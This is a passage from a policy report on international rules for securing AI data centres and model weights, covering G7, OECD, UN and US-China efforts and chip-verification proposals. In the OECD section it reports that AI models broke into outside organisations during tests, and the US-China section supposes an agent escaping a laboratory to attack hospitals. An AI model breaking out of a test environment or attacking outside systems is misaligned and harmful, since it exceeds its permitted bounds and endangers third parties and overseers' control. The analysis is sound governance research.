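The G7 is a multilateral forum, a recurring meeting of governments that agree on principles and pledges. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The G7 has the government backing that the SL5 Task Force's expert-backed draft lacks, but it has no engineers to write controls or auditors to check them. Its governments can agree on wording, invite companies to endorse it publicly, and later ask them what they have done. A company that ignores its pledge may face criticism, and other bodies may copy the wording into more binding documents.

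### A phrase that began at the White House

In July 2023 seven American AI companies promised the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and insider safeguards for their "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The G7 used the same phrase that October in its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Companies repeated it in the pledge they signed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, included it in the questions it began asking companies in 2025.

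Copying earlier texts saved the governments time and let a company that works in several countries respond to every government with one policy. But each new text started from the same concern, the theft of model weights, and covered sabotage and outages less.

The sixth of the G7 code's 11 actions covers security. Under it, developers should invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders throughout a system's life. The G7 lists model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets as assets developers may need to secure. Developers should assess their cybersecurity risks, keep and use weights in a suitably secure environment with limited access, manage vulnerabilities and review their security measures regularly. They should also run a programme to detect insider threats, consistent with how they protect their most valuable trade secrets.

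The comparison with trade secrets sets a weak standard, because a developer that guards its trade secrets badly can guard its weights just as badly and still follow the code. The code also has no guidance on power or cooling. Action 10 encourages companies to use international standards where appropriate, including for cybersecurity, but the G7 didn't name any.

In the code's favour, the governments agreed it about five months after launching the process, whereas ISO normally allows three years for a standard. They presented it as guidance for companies to follow while governments worked on more lasting rules, and promised to propose ways to monitor it.

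### What companies signed in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, so the pledge covered developers that G7 governments do not regulate domestically.

The signatories repeated the promise about cybersecurity and insider threats. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain at what level the company would consider risks intolerable and how it would keep them below that level, including through security controls for unreleased model weights.

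The Seoul text leaves out the G7's references to physical security, servers and datasets, but it set a deadline for companies to publish a document, so anyone could check whether a company had kept that part of its promise. About a dozen companies had published frameworks by early 2025. Some signatories missed the deadline, and the commitments set no penalty for doing so.

### Paris, New Delhi and the G7 in 2026

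About 60 countries endorsed the declaration from the Paris summit. It noted the voluntary commitments made in Seoul but added no new ones on security. Data centres came up mainly in connection with electricity and investment, and President Macron announced €109 billion of planned spending on AI in France. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. One of the British government's complaints was that the text did not deal sufficiently with national security.

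In the days before the summit, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published a risk analysis for AI systems with agencies from other countries. The analysis lists an attack on the infrastructure that hosts a model as one route into the system. It was specialist advice that companies did not pledge to follow.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, developers pledged in the Frontier AI Impact Commitments to publish statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages and cultural settings. Neither pledge concerns the security of model weights or data centres. The companies did not withdraw their Seoul promise, but this was the second summit in a row that did not strengthen it.

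The G7 took up the subject again through the OECD. In May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris, the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the form companies use to report how they apply the Hiroshima code. The new version kept the code's three kinds of security and made the questions about them much more specific.

### From open questions to tick boxes

The G7's digital working group had asked for such a scheme in 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested it with companies that year and opened it in February 2025.

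In the first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, companies answered one security question in their own words. It had five parts:

- how the company assesses cybersecurity risks;
- how it protects its most valuable secrets, and where it keeps weights, algorithms, servers and datasets;
- how it manages vulnerabilities;
- how often it reviews its security measures;
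- whether it has a programme to detect insider threats.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* replaces most of the earlier open-ended security questions with checkboxes. A company can tick boxes to report that it restricts physical access to servers and GPUs, stores weights in access-controlled environments, uses trusted execution environments (the enclaves used in confidential computing) where feasible, or vets staff before hiring them. One open-ended question remains, about the company's main security measures and which of them apply to particularly sensitive assets. The question about how often a company reviews its security is now a checkbox stating that it does so "regularly".

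*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, January 2026), a study of the first round, found that companies had benefited from writing the reports, but that the scheme's flexibility limited comparison and left its purpose and audience unclear. The new form addresses part of this criticism, because tick boxes make reports easier to compare. But a company with a keypad on the server room door can tick the same box about physical access as one with guards, interlocking doors and a rule that nobody enters alone.

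Another box allows a company to report that it has delegated its security responsibilities by contract to a "model or infrastructure provider". Suppose a developer trains its model on accelerators rented from a data centre operator. The developer can truthfully tick that box for physical access, insider threats and the storage of weights. The operator has no duty to file a report. If it files one anyway, it must describe itself as "other", because the form's only named roles are model developer, application developer and deployer. The public could therefore read the developer's complete report and learn nothing about the data centre's security.

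Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD officials check that a reporting organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They don't assess whether the answers are true. The organisation attests to their accuracy and must report again at least once a year.

The OECD may remove an organisation from its public list for missing that deadline, giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report. Nobody at the OECD investigates, so inaccuracies and inconsistent conduct come to light only if a journalist, an employee or a security incident exposes them. The OECD doesn't appear to have announced any removals.

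The OECD also tells companies not to include confidential or sensitive information in their reports, because it publishes them in full. The best evidence, such as the results of a simulated break-in, will therefore usually be left out. The OECD may request supporting material that it doesn't publish, but this would add little without anyone to assess it.

### Sixty reports, ten of them French

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in the first year, but Meta and xAI, which had signed the Seoul commitments, did not. No organisation from China, or from the G7 members Italy and the United Kingdom, has reported in either year.

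France shows that a host government can increase participation. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency. They include the Paris transport operator RATP and several small software companies. Many of the organisations in both rounds have little to do with AI data centres, including a preparatory school in Korea that has reported twice. The OECD wanted small firms to take part, and version 2.0 has attracted them. But the number of reports is a poor measure of how many important sites the scheme covers. No company whose main business is renting out data centre space or accelerators appears on the list.

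At the launch of version 2.0, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had promised to report under it. By the end of November, only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the OECD's site. Mistral AI, Capgemini and SoftBank were among those without one. Anthropic was not on the list but filed a report.

### What five companies disclose

Companies reported on security very differently in 2025. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) names four international standards that the company uses for cybersecurity, two on security management and cloud services and two on receiving and handling vulnerability reports. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Anthropic answered the whole security question by referring to its own website. A link can lead to fuller and more recent information than a form, but Anthropic can change the page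 at any time, so later readers may not find what the company was relying on in 2025.

Several companies also drew on frameworks they had written for other purposes. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) begins with its Preparedness Framework, and Microsoft's report cites the company's Frontier Governance Framework. The table therefore combines the 2025 reports with the companies' frameworks and certificates from around that time.

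| Company | Standard or framework | What it covers | Attacker considered | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of four AI services | Left open by the standard | Certificate |
| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 42001 and its own ASL-3 safeguards | AI management, and the weights of its most capable models | Most non-state attackers, under ASL-3 | Certificate for the first, its own account of the second |
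| Google | RAND's levels | Models with certain dangerous capabilities | Depends on the level | Recommended levels, with no published assessment |
| Microsoft | ISO/IEC 27001, 27017, 29147 and 30111 | Security management, cloud services and vulnerabilities | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for models it rates high-risk | Statement that it uses the standards |
| OpenAI | Its own Preparedness Framework | Models it rates as highly capable | No RAND level | Its own description of controls |

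These companies define coverage by model or service, whereas ISO/IEC 22237 defines it room by room. Coverage by model or service suits a developer whose model may move between data centres, but it doesn't show whether a particular hall is secure. The entries on attackers are also hard to compare. Microsoft and Anthropic both include criminals, but Microsoft also includes insiders, while Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders.

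The OECD (2025) analysed the first reports and said that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. It relied on the companies' own accounts. An official summary can make such claims look better established than they are, especially to readers who don't know they are unverified.

Version 2.0 includes boxes for isolated test environments and for restrictions on internet access during tests. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both filed reports, and both disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. The OECD asks whether a safeguard exists, not how well it works, so a company could truthfully tick both boxes even if its restrictions later failed.

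### The network of AI institutes

Several governments have set up institutes, usually called AI safety or security institutes, to study advanced AI. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, formed an international network of these institutes in November 2024. The network has mainly compared ways of testing models and run joint tests. In December 2025 it changed its name to refer to measurement, evaluation and science, which describes its work more accurately.

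The international network of AI safety institutes doesn't appear to have published any guidance on protecting data centres. The OECD's reporting form is consistent with this. Companies state on it whether an institute from the network took part in testing their models for risks, but the questions about servers, weights and insiders don't mention the institutes. Microsoft's work with the American, Australian, British and Singaporean institutes over the past year was also on evaluation, according to IT Brief UK.

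Individual institutes do more than the network. The American institute helped write NIST's draft on AI data centres, but it did so as part of NIST, not for the network. The security of test environments would suit the network better. Its members already run tests together, and a shared method for checking that a test environment is sealed would use their expertise without requiring them to learn about physical security and cooling plants.

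### Who was in the room

The G7 governments broadly trust one another and can agree quickly, but most countries had no part in writing the Hiroshima code, and this exclusion falls short of the World Trade Organization's openness principle. Japan has tried to widen support through a Friends Group of countries that back the process. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) lists 66 countries and regions, along with 38 companies and other organisations in a partners' community. Joining signals approval, but members from outside the G7 joined after the G7 had settled the text. A government that wants a vote from the start would need a forum open to every state, such as the United Nations.

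NTT, the Japanese telecommunications group, joined the task force that prepared the first version of the reporting scheme, and Microsoft contributed to the task force for version 2.0. Both companies also file reports under the scheme. Their involvement probably made the questions more practical, and companies are less likely to complete a voluntary form they find unreasonable. It may also help explain why the form has no question about which attackers a company can stop or when an outsider last tested its defences, though the OECD has not published enough about the drafting to show this.

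Governments outside the G7 would have more reason to object if their companies had to be on the OECD's list to win contracts. The OECD discourages such a requirement by stating that it does not endorse the practices of listed companies or certify that they comply with the code.

### Practices that changed

The clearest effect of the pledges is that more developers have published frameworks for severe risks. Only a few had done so before the Seoul summit, and about a dozen had within a year of it. These frameworks generally address the security of model weights, so outsiders can now cite a company's own target when they question its security.

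Pressure of this kind has mostly concerned transparency. *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (Fortune, April 2025) reported that Google had released the model without the usual safety document. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, criticised leading laboratories for falling behind on such reports, and cited their promises to the White House and under the G7 code. Google published a short document about a week later. It may have planned to do so anyway, but its critics could point to a specific promise. They could also see that the document was missing, whereas outsiders would find it much harder to notice that a checkpoint store was unsecured.

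NTT gives one of the few accounts of how the Hiroshima process changed a company internally. It says in the University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2025), a Japanese guide to the reporting scheme, that contributing to the process strengthened support within the group for its worldwide AI policies. That could matter to a security manager who needs cooperation from subsidiaries in other countries. However, NTT benefits from being seen as a leader in the field, and it doesn't name a specific safeguard it introduced as a result.

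In other cases, it is hard to tell whether the commitments caused a company to act. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate under four pledges, including the G7 code and the Seoul commitments. Anthropic obtained the certificate in January 2025, before the OECD opened its reporting scheme, and customers were reason enough to want one. No public evidence shows that a developer rebuilt a server hall, separated a management network or moved its model weights because of a G7 or summit pledge.

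Law may explain more of the recent activity. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five leading developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, says the frameworks still have "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a chapter on security. Its other headings include two terms that are not in the Hiroshima code: "systemic risk acceptance determination", which comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and "critical safety incident", which comes from a Californian law.

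## The United Nations and proposals for international inspection

Every member state has a vote in the UN General Assembly, so countries that had no part in the G7 code can help write rules there. The UN has published norms on how states should treat each other's critical infrastructure in cyberspace, and it has recently set up two bodies on AI. None of these gives the UN the power to send inspectors into an AI data centre. Some researchers want an international body to have that power, because a government has little reason to rely on a rival's pledge it can't check.

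### What the cyber norms cover

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. Under one of them, a state should not conduct or knowingly support a cyber operation that breaches international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its services to the public. Under others, states should protect their own critical infrastructure and respond to appropriate requests for help from states whose critical infrastructure is under attack.

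The norms are voluntary. On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them, and on the same day hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, and Russia denied involvement. Breaking a norm has no set penalty, though other governments can cite the breach when they impose sanctions.

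In 2021, a later group of experts issued further guidance that left each government to decide which infrastructure is critical and gave examples such as energy, water, health care, finance and telecommunications. The examples do not include data centres, but a government may still classify them as critical. Britain designated its data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The long-standing American list of 16 critical sectors includes information technology and communications but has no separate entry for data centres.

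The norm applies less obviously to a site that only trains models than to a general cloud facility. Hackers who shut down a hospital's records clearly impair a service to the public. If hackers stop the training of next year's model, nobody outside the company loses a service that day, so a government could argue that the norm doesn't apply.

Copying a model's weights probably falls outside the norm too, because it does not damage or interrupt anything. The closest commitment is a bilateral agreement from September 2015, in which Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through cyberspace for commercial advantage. The agreement never covered spying for military purposes, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

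### The panel, the dialogue and the Security Council

In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members summarise research for governments but may not prescribe policy. The dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. The founding resolution limits both to non-military uses of AI and sets topics for the dialogue, including safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, open-source software and the shortage of AI capacity in developing countries. Data centre protection is not a separate topic, although a delegate could raise it under safe and trustworthy systems.

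The Security Council heard a briefing on AI in September 2026. Unlike the panel and the dialogue, the council can impose duties on every state, but only by adopting a resolution. That takes nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member such as the United States or China. Neither the briefing nor the Geneva meeting is known to have produced a decision on protecting data centres.

The two countries also disagree about how much the UN should do. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has said his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said in September 2026 that China wanted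 the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. That preference concerns where governments should talk and doesn't commit China to admitting foreign inspectors.

### The Gulf strikes under three sets of rules

Amazon first said only that "objects" had hit a site in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, according to Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*. Two days later it confirmed that drones had damaged its data centres there and in Bahrain, as Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports. Drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain region again later that month, but Amazon didn't confirm whether a building had been damaged, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026).

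An operator that follows the building standard ISO/IEC 22237 chooses physical Protection Classes and can plan for explosions, but the standard places no duty on anyone who launches a drone attack. It is more useful for limiting the damage from an attack than for preventing one. For example, an operator can choose and lay out fire suppression systems to reduce the kind of water damage that Amazon described in Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026).

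The UN's cyber norms didn't apply to the strikes, because a drone attack is not a cyber operation. If Iranian hackers had switched off the cooling instead, customers might have suffered the same outage, and other governments could have cited the norms against Iran.

The law of armed conflict governs what the two sides may attack, whichever weapon they use. An attacker may target an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at that time. Iran and the United States have not ratified the 1977 treaty that contains this definition, but lawyers widely regard the definition as binding on every state. The UN Charter governs the separate question of whether Iran could lawfully use force against its neighbours at all.

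Cloud computing makes the test hard to apply. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, a newsletter article, the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, and the strikes disrupted banking, payments and food delivery. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it targeted the Bahrain site because of American military work, but that work would matter legally only if it was done in that particular building, and an attacker can rarely see which building a cloud customer is using. An attack may also bring little military advantage if the armed forces can move their software to another region within minutes.

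Even if the building was a lawful target, the attacker had to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Deaths and wrecked civilian property count as harm. Lawyers disagree about whether lost data and interrupted banking also count, though these may be the main civilian harm from an attack on a data centre.

| Event | Building standard | UN cyber norms | Law of armed conflict |
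|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves cut through the fence | Barriers and alarms | Do not apply | Does not apply |
| A state's hackers stop the cooling in peacetime | Backup cooling | Apply if the site is critical infrastructure | Does not apply |
| A state's drones hit the hall in a war | Can limit the damage | Do not apply | Applies |
| A state's spies copy the weights over the network | Little help | Probably do not apply | Does not prohibit spying as such |

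No UN body appears to have ruled on whether the data centres were lawful targets. The UN's forum on cyber norms deals with cyber operations, and the AI dialogue excludes military matters. The Security Council could take up such an attack as a matter of war and peace, but a resolution condemning it would not set rules for protecting data centres.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

While the UN discussed AI among all its members, the United States and China began bilateral talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that teams from the two countries discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. After a summit between Trump and Xi later that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents.

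The two governments used different names for the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council on a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "SI", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The difference may be trivial, but officials will need a shared definition to decide whether something is an "SI incident".

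They also need to decide what would trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, many of the break-ins that AI developers disclosed in 2026 might not have triggered a warning. Triolo added that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, so that it knows when to warn the other.

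The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

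After the leaders met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). VOA found no such agreement in the written statements. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next formal round. Neither government appears to have published a result.

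The closest nuclear precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Both sides gained from preventing a misunderstanding, and neither had to let the other into its bases. The AI channel could work the same way if an agent escaped from an American laboratory and began attacking Chinese hospitals. But a channel is only useful if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

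The channel has little to do with how either country guards its data centres. No government will use it to report a theft by its own spies, and neither side has gained the right to inspect the other's security or count its chips.

### Counting chips and watching the doors

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor national rules on advanced AI and, at a late stage, inspect data centres. Under the proposal, countries without an approved system of regulation could not import the best chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes in more detail what inspectors would do. Thiergart also leads the SL5 Task Force.

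Suppose the invented company Tarnholt declares 20,000 accelerators, and an agreement forbids moving any of them without notice. Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If a share *f* of the chips is missing and they check *n* positions at random, their chance of finding at least one gap is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If Tarnholt has secretly moved 200 chips, *f* is 1 per cent, and 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of noticing. If it has moved only 20, the chance falls to about 26 per cent. This lower chance may be acceptable, because 20 chips are too few to train a frontier model in any reasonable time, but it would not be if a hundred operators each moved 20 chips to the same place.

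The count is valid only for the day of the visit, so Scher and Thiergart would add cameras to make sure that declared chips stay in the building. Inspectors have monitored exits before. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Accelerators are much easier to hide than missiles, however, and some would leave Tarnholt legitimately for repair. If 5 per cent were sent out each year, about three would leave every day, and inspectors would have to match each with a serial number and a replacement.

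Chips could instead report their own location. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds to a server within five milliseconds can't be more than about 500 kilometres away. The chip signs its response with a secret key. If someone extracts the key, another machine can respond in the chip's place, so the method needs chips that resist tampering better than current ones do.

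None of these checks would find chips that an operator never declared. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory, because few companies can make them, and expect this to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

### Checking the work

A chip in its declared location may still be used for prohibited work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by RAND researchers and colleagues that had not gone through formal peer review, distinguishes two tasks for inspectors: verifying that declared work follows the rules, and verifying that nobody is doing undeclared work in either known or hidden data centres.

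One method is compute accounting. The operator declares what its chips have done, inspectors verify as much of this as they can, and the operator shows that the unverified time isn't enough for a violation. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that Belfield says has become common in regulation. If each of Tarnholt's accelerators performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the whole cluster performs

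20,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations a year.

If inspectors can account for 90 per cent of the chips' time, the remaining 10 per cent is enough for 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the limit, so Tarnholt couldn't have broken the agreement alone that year. Four similar companies could just reach the limit by pooling their unexplained time. The calculation also assumes that hidden work runs no more efficiently than inspectors expect, and Baker and colleagues list estimating the best possible efficiency as an unsolved research problem.

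To verify declared work, inspectors could repeat parts of it. If Tarnholt divides a training run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 50 of them, repeating 60 randomly chosen segments gives inspectors about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false segment. They would need to use the same starting checkpoint, data and code, and allow for small numerical differences between runs. Tarnholt could also try to construct a false segment that passes the test, which is another of the paper's open problems.

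A cheaper option would make large training runs physically impractical. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to anything else. The slow links can carry a chatbot's answers, but not the much larger data exchanges needed to train one big model across many groups. Like the SL5 draft's cap on outgoing data, they would also slow down a thief, but they would prevent permitted large training runs as well as forbidden ones.

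Baker and colleagues also consider staff interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work. These need little new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work, because a government could assign a secret project to a few loyal people.

### Why the inspectors' room needs guards

Repeating 60 of 1,000 segments takes 6 per cent of the original computation. Inspectors with 2,000 accelerators would need 60 days to do this for a 100-day run on Tarnholt's 20,000. Their facility would be a small AI data centre holding checkpoints, data and code from competing developers, perhaps from competing countries. It would therefore be a more attractive target for thieves than any one developer's data hall.

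If the agreement were between the United States and China, the room would have to be secure against both governments, and each would suspect any chip, lock or guard that the other supplied. Verification therefore faces the same unsolved security problems as the SL5 standard, and two rivals must also trust the result. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted facility "a tall order". Baker and colleagues propose starting with small clusters that both sides can physically secure.

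Inspection could also weaken a data centre's security. A foreign inspector with a camera would break the SL5 draft's rules for protected areas. Devices that record the traffic between chips are even riskier, because that traffic can reveal the model. After the Gulf strikes, governments may hesitate to give an international agency a list of data centres' locations and chip counts, since an enemy could use it to choose targets.

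The suspicion of spying has a historical basis. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. An AI agency would give spies a similar opportunity, and the secrets they could steal would have greater commercial value.

| Method | What it can show | What it could expose | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical chip count | Whether declared chips are present | The building's layout and equipment | Permission to enter |
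| Cameras at the doors | Whether chips leave | Staff movements and deliveries | Agreement on where to put them |
| Location reports from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Its general location | Chips that resist tampering |
| Repeating part of the work | Whether declared work is genuine | Code, data and weights | A facility that both sides trust |
| Recording traffic between chips | Undeclared work | Possibly the whole model | Tested devices and ways to analyse the traffic |
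| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Whatever the staff know | Evidence that staff would speak truthfully |

Designers can reduce the exposure by limiting what inspectors learn. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on instruments that would examine a sealed container of plutonium and show only whether it met agreed criteria, keeping the weapon's design secret. Building an instrument that both sides could trust was difficult, and the project ended without inspectors using one on real stockpiles. For AI, confidential computing might allow approved software to examine a model and report only pass or fail, but the TEE.fail attack suggests that the hardware this relies on can't yet withstand attacks by a state.

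Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. This makes inspection possible sooner, but it means relying at first on the methods that bring foreign officials closest to the equipment.

Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could concentrate power. Whoever controls monitoring devices that can switch off chips could shut down another country's data centres. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would slow enforcement.

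### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Belfield models his proposed agency on the IAEA, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Nuclear technology and AI both need expensive facilities and scarce inputs. By Belfield's count, each of the controlled nuclear goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have 1 to 3. On that measure, chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment.

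In other ways, AI data centres are harder to inspect than nuclear facilities. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, detect its radiation and check the accounts for missing material, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. The same accelerator can also switch between permitted and forbidden work within a day. Better training methods keep reducing the computation that a model needs, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little. If methods kept improving at their 2012–2023 rate, an agreement that forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have to lower its limit to about an eighth of that after two years to keep the same models out of reach. Inspectors would then have to watch many smaller sites. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms or progress in distributed training would weaken his case.

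The IAEA's record is also a reason for caution. Its inspectors visited Iraq regularly in the 1980s and checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a large secret weapons programme, some of it at sites they had been visiting. Governments responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each country chooses whether to join. Baker and colleagues' distinction between declared and undeclared work addresses the same weakness.

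Inspection modelled on the IAEA would also apply unequally across countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, accept it only at facilities they offer. An AI agency on that model could inspect a new data centre in Kenya but would have no right to enter the largest ones in Texas or Inner Mongolia. Control over chip imports wouldn't solve this, since the United States leads the supply chain and China is developing its own chips. The missile treaty that put inspectors at Votkinsk is a better precedent for these two countries, because it gave both sides equal rights to inspect each other.

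No international body has any of these powers over AI data centres now. The IAEA's mandate covers nuclear material. The International Telecommunication Union writes voluntary Recommendations and has no inspectors. In 2024 an advisory body appointed by the UN secretary-general considered an international AI agency and decided against recommending one at that stage. Tarnholt has to admit only officials and auditors who have a right of entry under its country's laws, its contracts or its licences. The United States and China could agree to start counting each other's chips without waiting for new technology, but neither government appears to have offered to do so.

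## Laws that refer to security standards

A national regulator may have a right to enter an AI data centre, although no international inspector does. The regulator needs requirements to check during an inspection. Few legislators know how to protect a data centre, so several recent laws borrow from standards. These laws copy a standard's content, accept compliance with it as evidence of obeying the law, or require companies to disclose which standards they use.

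### Copying, presuming and disclosing

When a legislator copies a standard's content into law, the rule binds every company the law covers, including those that have never bought the standard. Anyone can read the law for free, whereas ISO and IEC sell most of their standards. But the copy doesn't change when the committee revises the original, so the law may keep requiring a method that the experts have dropped.

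Under a presumption of conformity, the law sets only a broad goal, such as "an appropriate level of cybersecurity", and leaves the detail to a standard. In the EU, the European Commission asks a recognised European standards organisation to write the standard, checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement unless a regulator proves otherwise.

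Following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity only with the requirements that the standard covers. If a standard deals with poisoned training data but not stolen weights, following it creates no presumption about protection against theft. ETSI's specification for AI computing platforms creates no presumption under the EU AI Act because it isn't a harmonised standard. ETSI's EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but that status alone doesn't create the presumption either.

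Disclosure laws are the least demanding, since they require a company to publish how it uses standards but not to follow any particular one. They are enforced through the risk of public embarrassment and, if they also forbid false statements, the risk of prosecution.

### Which data centres NIS2 covers

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 requires companies in important sectors, including providers of cloud computing and data centre services, to manage their cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents. It generally applies to companies with at least 50 staff, or with a turnover and balance sheet above €10 million. For the most important companies, the maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Member states had until October 2024 to pass national laws putting the directive into effect.

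The directive covers the invented company Tarnholt because it rents out accelerators. It may not cover a developer that trains models in its own building, because the preamble excludes data centres that a company owns and runs for its own purposes from the term "data centre service". The developer could still be covered if, for instance, it also sells cloud services. But the category that seems made for AI data centres can leave out a site holding some of the most valuable weights.

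Cloud and data centre companies often work across borders, so the Commission wrote one set of detailed rules for them, which applies directly in every member state. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) entered into force on 7 November 2024, according to Hunton's *Implementing Regulation Developing NIS2 Rules for Certain Digital Service Providers*. The Commission based the security requirements in its annex on European and international standards, and gives four examples:

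- ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security;
- ISO/IEC 27002, which gives guidance on the controls listed in ISO/IEC 27001;
- ETSI EN 319 401, written for trust services such as companies that issue digital certificates;
- CEN/TS 18026, a European specification for the security of cloud services.

The Commission makes no such claim for the thresholds that decide which incidents companies must report. Those are in the regulation's articles.

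### One control, from standard to legal duty

Four controls in ISO/IEC 27001 concern the boundary of a site. An organisation should set security perimeters around areas that hold information, control who enters them, secure its rooms and offices, and continuously monitor its premises for intruders.

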